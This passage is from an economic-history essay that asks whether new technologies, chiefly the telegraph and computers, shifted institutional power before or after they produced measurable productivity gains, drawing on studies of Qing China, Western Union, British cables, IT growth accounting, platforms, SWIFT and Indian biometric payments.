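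The merchants who gained most were often already strong. Hao and colleagues find that rice prices converged more in prefectures that were home to a long-distance trading group or had one of its clubhouses. They conclude that the telegraph increased these traders' commercial power. In this case the economic gain and the shift in power happened together, and both depended on networks the traders had built long before the telegraph.

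None of these studies measures output. They look at prices, and closer prices mean that goods and credit are better distributed, which is only one way to get more from an economy. Jiao and Cai's *选择性技术引入与早期大合流* (2024), on the selective adoption of technology, comes closer to measuring output. Using data from 1858 to 1937, they find that industrial firms were more likely to start up in places that had the telegraph. By 1910 the prefectures that got it first were also more urban and more densely populated, although the government may have connected its more important cities first.

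### What the Qing government gained

Relief after floods and droughts was one of the main duties of a Chinese emperor, and it depended on news from the provinces. Qing rules set deadlines for reporting disasters and required officials to verify the reports (Wan, Sun and Zhang 2023, *清代旱涝灾害奏报刍议*). But the reports travelled by courier, so if a telegraph network raised state capacity anywhere, it should have done so in disaster relief.

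*Telegraph, Media, and State Information Capacity* (2025) examines how much the telegraph improved the government's ability to learn about local disasters and provide famine relief. The lines were mostly military, so the government did not choose their routes with famine in mind. If connected places had more disaster reports and more relief than similar places without a line, the telegraph would therefore be a plausible reason.

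Slow reporting was only part of the problem, however. The great famine of 1876–79 in northern China struck before the domestic network existed, but the court knew enough to respond. *North China famine, 1876-79*, a historical case study, gives a contemporary estimate that the court cancelled more than 18 million taels of tax between 1876 and 1878, over a fifth of the imperial treasury's annual receipts. The court also spent more than 5 million taels on direct relief. Even so, historians estimate that roughly 9 to 13 million people died. Faster reports would have helped little if there was not enough grain or money to move it.

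Merchants seem to have done more with the telegraph in a bad harvest. *Communication Infrastructure and Stabilizing Food Prices* compares places before and after they were connected, and finds that the telegraph made extreme grain prices rarer and less severe. Prices reacted less to bad weather nearby and more to bad weather in other connected places, as one would expect if traders were sending grain to wherever it was scarce. This helped governments that wanted to prevent famine, but it gave them no control over the grain trade.

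As a public service, the telegraph performed badly. *Dashed Expectations* (Yoon 2013) traces the failure to the Telegraph Administration, a company founded in 1882 that had shareholders to pay. It kept prices high and avoided buying better machines, so it could not prevent delays even to government messages. Foreign diplomats complained of telegrams that took several weeks. As late as 1917, only 15 of some 1,800 machines could send and receive on the same wire at the same time. Secrecy was also poor. In August 1884, during a war with France, the court told its governors and generals to disguise telegrams by adding 20 to the code numbers or subtracting 20 from them.

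Thompson (2015), in *The Wire*, finds that the telegraph let Beijing and the provincial governors communicate much more quickly, and let the governors easily consult one another. The consequences became clear in the summer of 1900, when the Boxers, a violent movement against foreigners and Christians, besieged the foreign embassies in Beijing. The court sided with the Boxers and declared war on the foreign powers. Several governors in the south and centre instead agreed with foreign consuls to keep the peace in their own provinces, and they worked out their position largely by telegram. Sheng Xuanhuai, who headed the Telegraph Administration, helped arrange the agreement.

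These governors commanded their own troops and revenue and might have defied Beijing even without the telegraph. But the telegraph made it easier for them to refuse together, much as railways helped some minorities organize against the empires that built the lines.

That summer also showed how fragile the advantage was. In May and June, all the telegraph lines to Beijing were cut or destroyed. Foreign governments lost contact with their diplomats, and the court had to send messages by mounted courier to the nearest working telegraph stations. Allied troops then took over the route from Beijing to the coast, and the British landed a submarine cable in northern China that the Qing had long resisted. The peace settlement of 1901 recognized the foreign powers' right to guard the route, and China did not fully recover control of its telegraphs until after 1949. This loss is the best-documented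 power shift connected with the Chinese network, and it came nearly twenty years after the first lines.

### Washington news and American voters

The US Congress paid for Morse's first telegraph line. Morse hoped the government would also buy his system, because he thought a technology of such strategic value should not be in private hands, but the government declined. Congress refused to extend the line, and private investors bought it in 1846. Companies then built about 12,000 miles of line by 1850.

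The telegraph could still have changed politics by bringing people news faster. Before the telegraph, when President William Harrison died in 1841, newspapers reported it five days later in Cleveland and nine days later in St Louis. Wang (2025), in *The Electric Telegraph, News Coverage, and Political Participation*, studied how voting changed as the lines spread between 1844 and 1852. Most newspapers couldn't afford telegrams, so small-town weeklies copied Washington news from the big-city dailies that paid for it. Wang therefore measured each county's distance to the nearest daily paper with a telegraphic link to Washington, and compared changes in turnout between counties in the same state.

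Counties that came about 260 miles closer to such a newspaper, a typical difference, had presidential turnout about 3.2 percentage points higher, on an average of around 71%. Many of the changes in distance came from lines built far away, which had little to do with local conditions. Between 1840 and 1844, before the telegraph, the counties that later came closest had not been gaining voters faster than others. The effect was larger in counties that already had a newspaper. Among 102 small-town weeklies, those with better access to Washington news printed more about Congress, the presidency and the conflict over slavery.

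Higher turnout was an early political effect, appearing within eight years of the first line. But it was not a shift in institutional power, because nobody lost power. Wang finds little sign that either party gained votes at the other's expense, and no change in how congressmen voted or how many bills they introduced.

### Western Union and the Associated Press

Power over the American telegraph went to a company. At first the industry was fiercely competitive. In 1851 the census counted 75 telegraph companies, ten of which ran lines into New York City, and competition cut rates on the route to Buffalo by more than half. But a message from Boston to St Louis might pass through five firms, and if it arrived garbled, none of them took responsibility. Companies with connecting lines had good reason to merge, and so did companies that competed on the same route.

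In the 1850s the six largest regional firms divided the business among themselves in a pooling agreement known as the Treaty of Six Nations. They then began to absorb one another. By 1866 Western Union had taken over its last two large competitors and had more than 90% of the market. Nonnenmacher calls it the first nationwide industrial monopoly. For most of the rest of the century, 30% to 40% of Western Union's revenue was profit.

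The company did not use this power to raise prices. Its average price per message fell from $1.09 in 1867 to 30 cents in 1900, while traffic grew from 5.8 million messages to 63.2 million. Multiplying price by quantity gives revenue of about $6 million in 1867 and $19 million in 1900, both slightly less than 0.1% of national output. A national monopoly over fast communication therefore barely showed up in GDP, and that would still have been true if the company had charged half or twice as much.

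Western Union also gained influence through the newspapers. In the 1840s several New York papers had formed the Associated Press to share the cost of telegraphed news, and similar regional associations followed. After 1866 these associations agreed to give Western Union their business in return for low rates and reliable access to the wires. Newspapers that depended on those rates had less reason to support a competitor or a government takeover. A paper outside the associations had great difficulty getting national news, and members could usually keep local rivals out.

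In the presidential election of 1876, which ended in months of dispute, the head of the western association was a friend and adviser of the Republican candidate, Rutherford Hayes. Democrats complained that the wire reports favoured Hayes. It is impossible to say whether the reports changed any votes, but the episode shows why people cared who controlled the wires, even though the telegraph was a tiny industry.

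Congress responded quickly with the Telegraph Act, which became law on 24 July 1866, four days before the Atlantic cable began working. The act let any telegraph company build along post roads and across public land. In exchange, the company had to give government messages priority, at rates set by the postmaster general, and had to sell its lines to the government at an appraised price if Congress chose to buy them after five years.

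In *The Telegraph Act of 1866*, the historian Joshua Wolff argues that the debate behind the law was a bold response to a monopoly of unprecedented size, though he concedes that the law itself is easy to dismiss as a weak compromise. Members of Congress had proposed regulating rates, encouraging competitors and buying Western Union outright. By accepting the act, the company also acknowledged that the government had a legitimate interest in how it served the public. Yet Western Union was among the act's main beneficiaries. When Florida gave another company the exclusive right to run telegraph lines in part of the state, the Supreme Court ruled in the late 1870s that the act overrode the state's grant, and Western Union could build there. Members of Congress introduced bills to regulate or compete with the company in almost every session, but its lobbyists stopped nearly all of them.

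### London and its governors

Cables also seemed to offer closer control over the British Empire. If London struggled to rule India because orders took weeks to arrive, a cable should have moved decisions from the viceroy in Calcutta to ministers in London. In November 1870, a few months after the cable opened, the Duke of Argyll, secretary of state for India, firmly told the viceroy that the government at home had final control. His dispatch restated an authority that Parliament had given London long before, and doesn't show that the cable made it easier to enforce.

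Two wars that began within a few months of each other are more revealing. South Africa had no cable until the end of 1879. In November 1878 the colonial secretary, Michael Hicks Beach, was trying to stop the high commissioner there, Sir Bartle Frere, from provoking the Zulu kingdom. He complained to the prime minister that "I cannot really control him without a telegraph", and added that he wasn't sure he could with one. Frere sent the Zulu king an ultimatum the next month, and war followed.

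India had a cable in September 1878, when the cabinet telegraphed the viceroy, Lord Lytton, to wait before sending a mission to Afghanistan. He sent it anyway, the Afghans turned it back, and Britain was at war there by November. Once a governor had committed the country's prestige, ministers found it hard to disown him, however quickly they could reach him. Viceroys complained of more interference from London after 1870, so the cable probably had some effect. A convincing test would compare how often governors defied their instructions before and after each colony was connected.

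Cables gave Britain a clearer advantage over other states. In August 1914 a British ship cut Germany's Atlantic cables. German diplomats then had to use lines that the British could tap, and in 1917 British codebreakers read a German telegram offering Mexico an alliance against the United States. This advantage had little to do with governing colonies, and it became decisive nearly fifty years after the cable that changed the cotton trade.

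### Merchants before monopolists

The telegraph's measured gains came before its effects on institutional power. Grain prices in Buffalo moved with New York's from 1848, eighteen years before Western Union won its monopoly. The Atlantic cable narrowed cotton price gaps in its first year, while British power over other countries' messages became important only much later. In China too, merchants were profiting from the telegraph while the government was still struggling to get its own telegrams through. The strongest candidate for an early political effect is the rise in American turnout, but no one lost power through it.

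The telegraph shifted power before it produced a gain large enough to measure in GDP. The largest national saving was probably on the railroads, which used telegrams to keep trains from colliding on a single track. Nonnenmacher cites an estimate that laying a second track across the whole American network in 1893 would have cost $957 million. At 6% interest, that is $57 million a year, or about 0.4% of output. This figure overstates the saving, because railroads would not have added a second track to their quietest lines. A forecaster who watched only GDP would therefore have wrongly concluded that Western Union's monopoly came before any economic effect of the telegraph.

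The contrast with steam and printing may come partly from better records. Newspapers printed cotton prices every working day, so Steinwender could look for a gain within weeks of the cable's opening, which nobody can do for the first steam engines or printed books.

It is less certain that the telegraph shifted power within governments before it raised output. In the United States, federal offices spread across the country as travel to Washington became faster, but telegraph lines ran beside the railways, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. In China, the telegraph let the Qing government send orders faster, but it also made it easier for governors to agree to ignore them.

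## Computers and the internet

The American government was already publishing productivity figures when businesses began buying computers in the 1950s, so economists could look for a gain while the technology spread. For decades they found little. Robert Solow wrote in a New York Times book review in July 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Computers are therefore a stricter test than steam or printing, because anyone who gained power from them before the mid-1990s did so while economists were looking for a gain in output and finding little.

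### The productivity paradox

The economist Dan Sichel divides recent American productivity growth into three periods. Output per hour in businesses outside farming grew by 1.6% a year from 1974 to 1995, by 3.2% from 1995 to 2004, and by 1.7% from 2004 to 2012.

The first period looked even worse at the time. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, used official figures from 1998 showing that productivity growth fell from about 3.1% a year in 1950–72 to 1.3% in 1972–88 and 0.8% in 1988–96. The slowdown continued as personal computers were reaching ordinary offices. Some economists blamed the statistics, and some thought enthusiasts had oversold computers. Others, including David, expected the gain to come late, as it had with electric motors, because firms first had to reorganize.

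Productivity growth had already risen when David finished his paper in January 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts it at 1.1% in 1995, 3.1% in 1998 and 3.8% in 1999. Optimistic academic economists were still waiting to see whether this was only a boom. Productivity then grew by 2.7% in 2001, a recession year, and by 4.3% in 2002, which convinced many observers that something had changed, about seven years after the acceleration began in 1995 or 1996.

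Estimates by Stephen Oliner and Sichel, which Crafts uses for his comparison with steam, show how much of the growth came from information technology (IT), meaning computers, software and communications equipment:

| Percentage points a year | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |
| From more IT equipment per hour worked | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
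| From greater efficiency in making IT | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Total from IT | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |
| From everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Everything else, from ordinary machinery to better-educated workers, added almost the same amount in each period, so on these estimates IT accounts for the entire acceleration. It also accounts for half of the growth between 1974 and 1990, when Solow could not see it in the productivity statistics. IT contributed 0.68 points a year in that period, well above the 0.38 that steam engines and railways together contributed at their peak.

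The estimate for the early period assumes that every dollar spent on computers earned a normal return. IT equipment earned 3.3% of business income from 1974 to 1990, and the amount of equipment per hour worked grew by about 12% a year. Multiplying the two gives the 0.41 in the table. Unused computers would raise this figure as much as well-used ones, and the waste would show up as lower total factor productivity. Growth accounting therefore shows that firms had bought enough computers to matter by 1990, but it doesn't show that they had done much good.

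The figure also depends on how statisticians measure prices. American price indexes adjust for improvements in speed and memory, so they show computer prices falling very fast. Nobody has made a similar adjustment for steam engines. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, estimated from British figures that the adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points a year. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, who define national income more broadly, put the contribution of IT equipment in 1973–90 at 0.32 points, compared with 0.52 in the version of Oliner and Sichel's estimates that Crafts used. Using the lower figure and removing the price adjustment reduces the total from IT to about 0.3, which is still more than steam contributed in any period except 1850–70.

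Electricity is a closer match. Crafts estimates that it added 0.56 percentage points a year to American growth between 1899 and 1929, including 0.98 in the 1920s. About 0.7 points of the 1920s figure came from redesigning factories, based on David and Wright's finding that electric motors added 2.4 points a year to productivity growth in manufacturing, which made up roughly 30% of the economy. Crafts found no such wider benefit from computers before 1995, and he thinks that if there was a productivity paradox, it was this absence.

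People at the time could not easily judge how much computers were contributing. A later review by Jorgenson and co-authors found that economists judged IT relatively unimportant in early studies and recognized its role only after the investment boom of the late 1990s. Economists now use growth accounts to date the gain to the 1970s and 1980s, but an observer in 1987 could not have dated it.

The boom lasted less than a decade. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, estimate that IT contributed 0.64 points a year from 2004 to 2012, slightly less than between 1974 and 1995. Part of the decline came from computer and chip manufacturers moving production abroad. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017) traces over 80% of the slowdown to manufacturing, wholesaling and retailing, which together account for only 28% of hours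 worked. Sprague (2021), an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, puts the cumulative loss of output since 2005 at $10.9 trillion, or $95,000 per worker.

### How firms used their computers

In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over a single year, firms that added computers gained about as much as they would expect to from any normal investment. Over five to seven years, they gained up to five times as much. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attribute the difference to organizational changes that firms made alongside the computers and that took years to produce benefits. Large firms were therefore already benefiting from computers before 1995, while national productivity growth was still slow.

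If reorganization matters, firms that buy the same computers should get different results depending on how they are managed. Europe and the United States seem to fit this pattern. Firms in both places paid roughly the same prices for IT, yet productivity growth slowed in Europe, from 2.3% a year in 1980–95 to 1.4% in 1995–2006, and rose in the United States, from 1.3% to 2.2%. But Europe also has different regulations, a more fragmented market and fewer graduates, any of which could explain the gap.

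Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012), in *Americans Do IT Better*, removed those differences by studying American companies' establishments in Britain. An American-owned warehouse in Leeds has the same laws, customers and labour market as a British-owned one next door. They used official records of more than 11,000 establishments between 1995 and 2003, of which about 8% belonged to American multinationals and 31% to multinationals from other countries. For each kind of owner they estimated *b* in

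log(output per worker) = *b* × log(IT capital per worker) + other inputs + establishment effect + industry-year effect

The establishment effect removes permanent differences between sites, so *b* measures how output per worker changed with a site's own IT stock. In the industries that use IT most, such as retailing, wholesaling and business services, *b* was 0.049 for American-owned sites and 0.012 for the rest, so a 10% increase in IT capital went with about 0.5% more output per worker at the American sites and 0.1% more elsewhere. Multinationals from other countries did no better than British firms. In industries that used less IT, American ownership made no clear difference.

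To check whether American companies had simply bought the British sites that already used computers best, Bloom and colleagues looked at sites that changed owner. Before a takeover, the sites that Americans later bought were no better at using IT than the ones other companies bought. Afterwards they were better, but only from the second year, which suggests that the new owners needed time to reorganize. The evidence from takeovers is weaker than the main result because it includes only 261 observations from before the change of owner, and the difference between before and after is significant only at the 10% level.

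Interviewers telephoned managers in 2006 to find out what the American companies did differently. They asked open questions about how the managers hired, promoted, rewarded and dismissed people, and the managers did not know their answers were being scored. American firms promoted good performers and removed bad ones faster, and across seven European countries these practices accounted for most of their advantage with IT. The interviews took place in a single year, so they cannot show whether such practices came before the computers.

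Bloom and colleagues estimated how much of the gap between American and European growth this could explain. IT per worker grew by about 22% a year. Multiplying that by the 0.037 difference in *b* gives 0.8 points of extra growth in industries that use a lot of IT. These industries employ about half of all workers, so the whole economy would grow 0.4 points a year faster. The gap was at least 0.8 points, so at least half of it remains unexplained. The calculation assumes that American firms had the same advantage at home as in Britain.

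### Superstar firms and platforms

When only some firms can make good use of a technology, they should take business from the others. Autor, Dorn and colleagues tested this in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), using the American economic census, which covers nearly all firms every five years. Between 1982 and 2012, the four largest firms in the average retail industry raised their share of sales by about 14 percentage points, or 2.3 points every five years. In manufacturing the rise was about 6 points. Companies with more than 5,000 employees also increased their share of jobs, from 28% in 1987 to 34% in 2016.

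Workers lost ground as the largest firms grew. In Autor and colleagues' model, the share of a firm's value added that goes to labour is

labour share = α ÷ *m*

where α measures how much the firm's output depends on labour and *m* is its markup, the ratio of price to the cost of making one more unit. Suppose α is 0.66. A firm with a markup of 1.1 pays out 60% to its workers, and a firm with a markup of 1.5 pays out 44%. If the second firm's share of the industry grows from a half to three quarters, labour's share of the whole industry falls from 52% to 48%, although neither firm has changed how it treats its workers. The census shows a similar pattern. Most of the fall in labour's share came from business moving to firms that already paid out less. In manufacturing industries where the top four firms' share rose by 10 points more than elsewhere, labour's share fell by about 1.5 points more.

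Whether these firms gained institutional power is less clear. A retailer may be large because it has the best prices, and the industries that became more concentrated also had faster growth in productivity and innovation. Autor and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that weak antitrust enforcement was the main cause of the concentration. They also point to similar trends in Europe, where regulators were tougher. They suggest that IT favours large firms because a system such as Walmart's for tracking stock costs a great deal to build and little to extend to another store. They propose other causes too, including tougher competition from globalization, but found that labour's share had not fallen further in the manufacturing industries most exposed to trade. They document an organizational advantage that grew at the same time as productivity.

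The internet platforms are a clearer case of power, and they came later. In August 2024 an American court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The judge found that the company had handled 80% of American queries in 2009 and nearly 90% by 2020. In 2021 Google paid other companies, including Apple, $26.3 billion to make its search engine the default. Apple opened its App Store in 2008 and took 30% of most sales, which software makers had to accept to reach iPhone users. It is reasonable to date both companies' power to about 2008, more than a decade after productivity growth sped up and several years after it slowed again.

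Some of the gain from the platforms may be missing from GDP, because people pay nothing for search or maps. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) estimated that the median American would want about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year. Most of the choices were hypothetical, and people rarely think carefully about money they won't receive. But even a small fraction of that amount would be a large benefit, and it would have begun in the 1990s, before the platforms were powerful.

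### Governments and citizens

Governments could also use the new networks against each other. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because new members want to join where others already are. A government with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it or shut a rival out, if it has the laws and agencies to do so.

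Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium that carries payment instructions between banks. Banks from 15 countries founded it in 1973, and it began operating in 1977. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed records from SWIFT's data centre in Virginia and searched them for terrorist financing. In 2012, under pressure from Washington, the European Union ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. SWIFT reconnected most of them in 2016 but suspended them again in 2018, although European governments wanted them to stay connected. Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half after 2011, but the European Union had also stopped buying Iranian oil, so the effect of the disconnection alone is unknown.

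The internet similarly let the United States see other countries' communications, since much of the traffic crossed American cables and American companies ran the largest services. From 2007 the National Security Agency collected users' data from Microsoft, Yahoo, Google and others under a programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Farrell and Newman point out that the United States seldom cut rivals off from the internet, because it had no legal means of doing so comparable to its financial sanctions. Their evidence is case histories, which show how governments used the hubs but do not measure how much those governments gained.

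Banks benefited from SWIFT long before governments did. *The Long-term Effect of Digital Innovation on Bank Performance* (Susan Scott, John Van Reenen and Markos Zachariadis, 2017) studied 6,848 banks in 29 countries and found that joining SWIFT made banks considerably more profitable in the long run, and that small banks benefited most. The United States began using the network for surveillance 24 years after it opened. Britain's advantage from its cables took about twice as long to become decisive.

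Computers also helped governments control their own officials. India's rural employment scheme promises paid work to any household that asks for it, but local officials had been keeping part of the money, for example by claiming wages for people who had not worked. Andhra Pradesh began issuing cards that let workers collect wages only after a fingerprint check. For *Building State Capacity* (2016), Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar persuaded the state to randomize the order in which 157 subdistricts, home to 19 million people, received the system.

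Two years later, only about half of the payments in the early subdistricts were going through the cards. Even so, workers there received their money sooner and earned about 24% more from the scheme than workers in the late subdistricts. Government spending on the scheme had not risen, so the extra money must have come from what officials used to keep. The share that went missing fell by about 41%. The state nearly scrapped the cards after local officials complained, although about nine in ten recipients preferred them.

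This is the best evidence in the historical cases that a technology raised state capacity, because who got it first was random. *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs* (2023), by the same researchers, found that poor households' total earnings rose by about 14%. Most of the increase came from private employers, who had to pay more once the public scheme was a real alternative. The state gained control over its payments at about the same time as household earnings rose, and the rise in private earnings depended on that control.

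A similar system in the state of Jharkhand, which required fingerprints for subsidized food, worked less well. In another randomized trial, the same researchers found that the requirement alone did not reduce theft. It cut benefits by 10% for people who had not previously registered an identity number. In Jharkhand, fingerprint checks increased the state's control over recipients before they increased its control over officials.

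Mobile internet seems to have weakened governments relative to their citizens. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2021) combined maps of 3G coverage with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. They compared how opinion changed in regions that gained coverage quickly and in regions that gained it slowly. As a check, they used the frequency of lightning, which damages equipment and so delays network construction for reasons unrelated to politics.

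As 3G coverage spread, approval of the government fell, but only where the government did not censor the internet. The fall was larger where it censored newspapers and television, and people with 3G became more aware of corruption that had really occurred. In European elections, governing parties lost votes as coverage grew, and populist parties gained them, while other opposition parties did not. A government loses power when it loses elections, not merely when its approval falls, and these electoral losses came after 2007, when productivity growth had already slowed. Governments that censor the internet kept their advantage, much as the Ottoman sultans had by restricting printing.

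### Who gained power before 1995?

The platforms, the use of SWIFT against Iran, the payment cards and the effects of 3G all came after productivity growth accelerated in 1995. If computers shifted power before they raised output, the evidence must come from the 1970s and 1980s, when fewer people used computers and fewer researchers studied their effects.

Paul Messinger and Chakravarthi Narasimhan (1995), in *Has Power Shifted in the Grocery Channel?*, found little evidence in the profits of American grocers and manufacturers that power had shifted to the grocers. Large retailers are often said to have gained power over their suppliers in those years because checkout scanners gave them data on what was selling. That power should have let them demand better terms and keep more of the profit. Grocers may have won better terms and passed the savings on to shoppers, in which case they kept little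 of the gain themselves.

Governments were also beginning to compare their computer files. In 1977 the American welfare department matched its lists of recipients against the federal payroll to find employees who were claiming benefits illegally. Congress passed a law in 1988 to regulate such comparisons. No study of these programmes is as rigorous as the Indian trial, and it's not clear how much fraud the programmes stopped.

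The airlines provide much better evidence, because both the method and the motive for using computers to take customers from competitors are on the public record. American Airlines built a computer system, Sabre, in the early 1960s to handle its own bookings, and in 1976 it and United began installing terminals in travel agencies. The screens listed the owner's flights ahead of its rivals', and agents made most of their bookings from the first screen. In 1983 American's president told Congress that this preferential display was the reason for having the system. The federal regulator banned the practice in 1984, after the two airlines had used it for about eight years.

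Microsoft's power was larger and lasted longer. In 1999 a federal judge found that the company had supplied more than 90% of operating systems for Intel-compatible personal computers in every year of the previous decade. From 1988 until the government forced Microsoft to end the practice in 1994, many computer makers paid it for every machine they sold, even those with a competitor's operating system. In 2001 an appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had monopoly power.

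Both cases support the claim that power shifts before output rises, if output is measured by the national statistics. Sabre and Microsoft were setting the terms for other companies well before 1995. But in each case, the gain in the industry itself came before the shift in power. American had used Sabre to handle bookings more cheaply for a decade before it put terminals in travel agencies. The estimates that Crafts uses show total factor productivity in computer manufacturing growing by about 11% a year between 1974 and 1990, and the resulting fall in the cost of computers created Microsoft's market.

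Military power is a stronger candidate for a shift that came before measured output rose. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces used satellite navigation, guided weapons and computerized gunsights against a large Iraqi army equipped mostly with older Soviet weapons. The coalition sent about 795,000 troops and lost about 240 to enemy action, fewer than one in 3,000. Many officers and analysts concluded that information technology had transformed warfare. The war took place four years before the technology raised American productivity growth.

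The political scientist Stephen Biddle disputed this in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). He used computer simulations of one tank battle in which a small American force had destroyed a much larger Iraqi one, and changed one factor at a time. American losses rose sharply when the simulated Iraqis avoided their worst mistakes, such as failing to dig in their tanks properly, or when the Americans fought without their best equipment. He concluded that the technology was so effective only because the enemy was unskilled. If so, the war is weaker evidence of an American advantage over a competent army than of one over Iraq.

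The military gain does not appear in measured output, because national accounts value an army at what the government spends on it. If two forces cost the same, the one that can win with a tenth of the casualties adds no more to GDP than the other.

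## Comparing the cases: does power come first or follow productivity?

Economists and historians can date both a shift in power and an economic gain for five of the six technologies. For the steam engine in mills and mines, they can date only the economic gain.

| Technology | First practical use | Power date | Who gained power, and over whom | Gain date | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
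| Printing | About 1450 | 1520s | German princes over the Catholic Church | Book trade: by 1500. Cities: 1500–1600. Whole economy: none found | Strong for the transfer of wealth, disputed for its link to printing |
| Steam in mills and mines | 1712 for pumping mines; 1776 for Watt's improved engine | None | – | Textile mills: 1840s. Whole economy: 1850–70 | Good for the gain |
| Railroads | 1830 | 1860s; about 1870 | Washington over local taxpayers and patrons; railroad companies over shippers and towns | Whole economy: 1830–50 in Britain, by 1859 in the United States | Good for Washington, fair for the companies |
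| Telegraph | 1844 | 1866 | Western Union over customers and newspapers | Grain and cotton markets: 1848 and 1866. Whole economy: too small to detect | Strong for cotton, good for the monopoly |
| Electricity | 1882 | About 1927 | Holding companies over customers, investors and state regulators | Single factories: about 1900. Power generation: 1910–20. Manufacturing: 1920s | Good |
| Computers | 1950s | 1976; about 1988; about 2008 | Airlines with booking systems, then Microsoft, then internet platforms, over firms that depended on them | Airline bookings: 1960s. Large firms: 1987–94. Whole economy: 1995 | Good for the gain, case histories for the power |

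The order depends mostly on where one looks for the productivity gain. In the industry or market that first used the technology, the gain usually came before the shift in power. Books became cheaper before princes seized monasteries, and utilities generated power more efficiently before holding companies bought them.

The record for whole economies is mixed. Railroads were already saving Americans money when federal offices began to spread. The holding companies took over in the middle of the 1920s surge in manufacturing. Airlines and Microsoft were dictating terms to other companies before computers visibly raised national productivity growth. Nobody has measured a national gain from printing or the telegraph.

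Both results are partly automatic. People adopt a technology because it helps them, so somebody nearly always gains from it before anybody gains power through it, while national totals hide gains in small industries. Measured by the output of the parties involved, the gain came first for Western Union, the holding companies and Washington. The order is unknown for the German princes because nobody has yearly output figures for their territories. The best candidates for power coming first are smaller or harder to interpret. Swedish school inspectors used a railway network that was too small to raise national output much, and the American army of 1991 may have owed its victory partly to an unskilled enemy.

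The dates in the second column are also debatable. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) separates a technology's breakthrough from its first usable product, which for electricity is the Niagara transmission line of 1896 and for computers the personal computers of 1977. If we count from those dates, the holding companies took about 31 years to gain power instead of 45, and Microsoft took 11 instead of more than 30. The choice of starting date changes how long each shift took but cannot change whether power or output moved first.

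The gap in the evidence on steam partly reflects what economists have chosen to study. In 1841 and 1842 the British used steam gunboats on Chinese rivers in the war that won them Hong Kong. At the time, mill and mine engines were adding only about 0.04 percentage points a year to British growth. This may be an early power shift, but to show that, someone would have to separate the effect of steam from that of the navy's guns and training.

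### Ding's argument that national power follows diffusion

The best case for power following output comes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that technological revolutions let some great powers overtake others mainly because those countries use the new technology throughout their economies. He thinks this matters much more than dominating a new industry. The usual explanation, which Ding calls the leading-sector theory, is that a country invents something, dominates the new industry and uses the profits to pull ahead.

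Ding argues that a general-purpose technology such as electricity soon becomes available to every advanced country, but engineers have to adapt it to each industry. A country with many competent engineers can do this in more places than a country with a few brilliant scientists. Ding calls the education and training that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure". Productivity then grows faster across the whole economy, and the lead compounds. If output per person grows by 2% a year in one country and 1.2% in a rival that started level, the first country is 37% ahead after forty years. The ranking of the great powers changes only after such a lead has built up.

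*From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024) summarizes how Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. In Britain from about 1780 to 1840, productivity and industrial output began to rise sharply only decades after inventors introduced the spinning jenny and the water frame. Ding credits the gradual spread of machinery and factories, not the cotton industry alone. Between 1870 and 1914, Germany had the best chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries and overtook Britain. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and semiconductors, but American firms put computers to wider use, and Japan never caught up with the United States.

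Japan is the most useful of the three cases because the two theories predict different outcomes for it. But there are other explanations for why Japan fell short of the United States. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews of Ding's book, includes one by the political scientist David Kang, who thinks that Japan had too few people to match the American economy and that its governments avoided necessary reforms. With about half the American population, Japan would have needed twice the American income per head. Ding replies that he ranks countries by a combination of economic size and efficiency, not size alone, and that Japan's GDP reached 71% of the American figure in the early 1990s. His reply shows that Japan was a serious competitor, but not that slow diffusion held it back.

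Ding's conclusion follows partly from his definition of power. If a great power is a country with a large and efficient economy, its power can hardly rise before its output does. He is open about this, and told the newsletter ChinaTalk that he was most focused on economic power. In testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, Ding (2023) said that his work has less bearing on military power, prestige and control of supply chains, where being first to innovate may matter more. On a podcast from the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), he added that the book does not claim to explain Britain's rise as a whole.

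The order varies for institutional power. The United States had the world's largest economy well before 1914 but began to set the rules of international finance only in 1944, when it led the Bretton Woods conference. That fits Ding's order, with a further delay between output and power. Japan fits in a different way, because leading an industry did not give it much leverage. In 1986, when Japanese firms dominated the market for memory chips, the Japanese government accepted an American demand to stop selling chips below cost. Britain is a counterexample. The East India Company was collecting Bengal's taxes by 1765, before the period when Ding thinks machinery raised Britain above its rivals, although English productivity had been growing slowly since about 1600.

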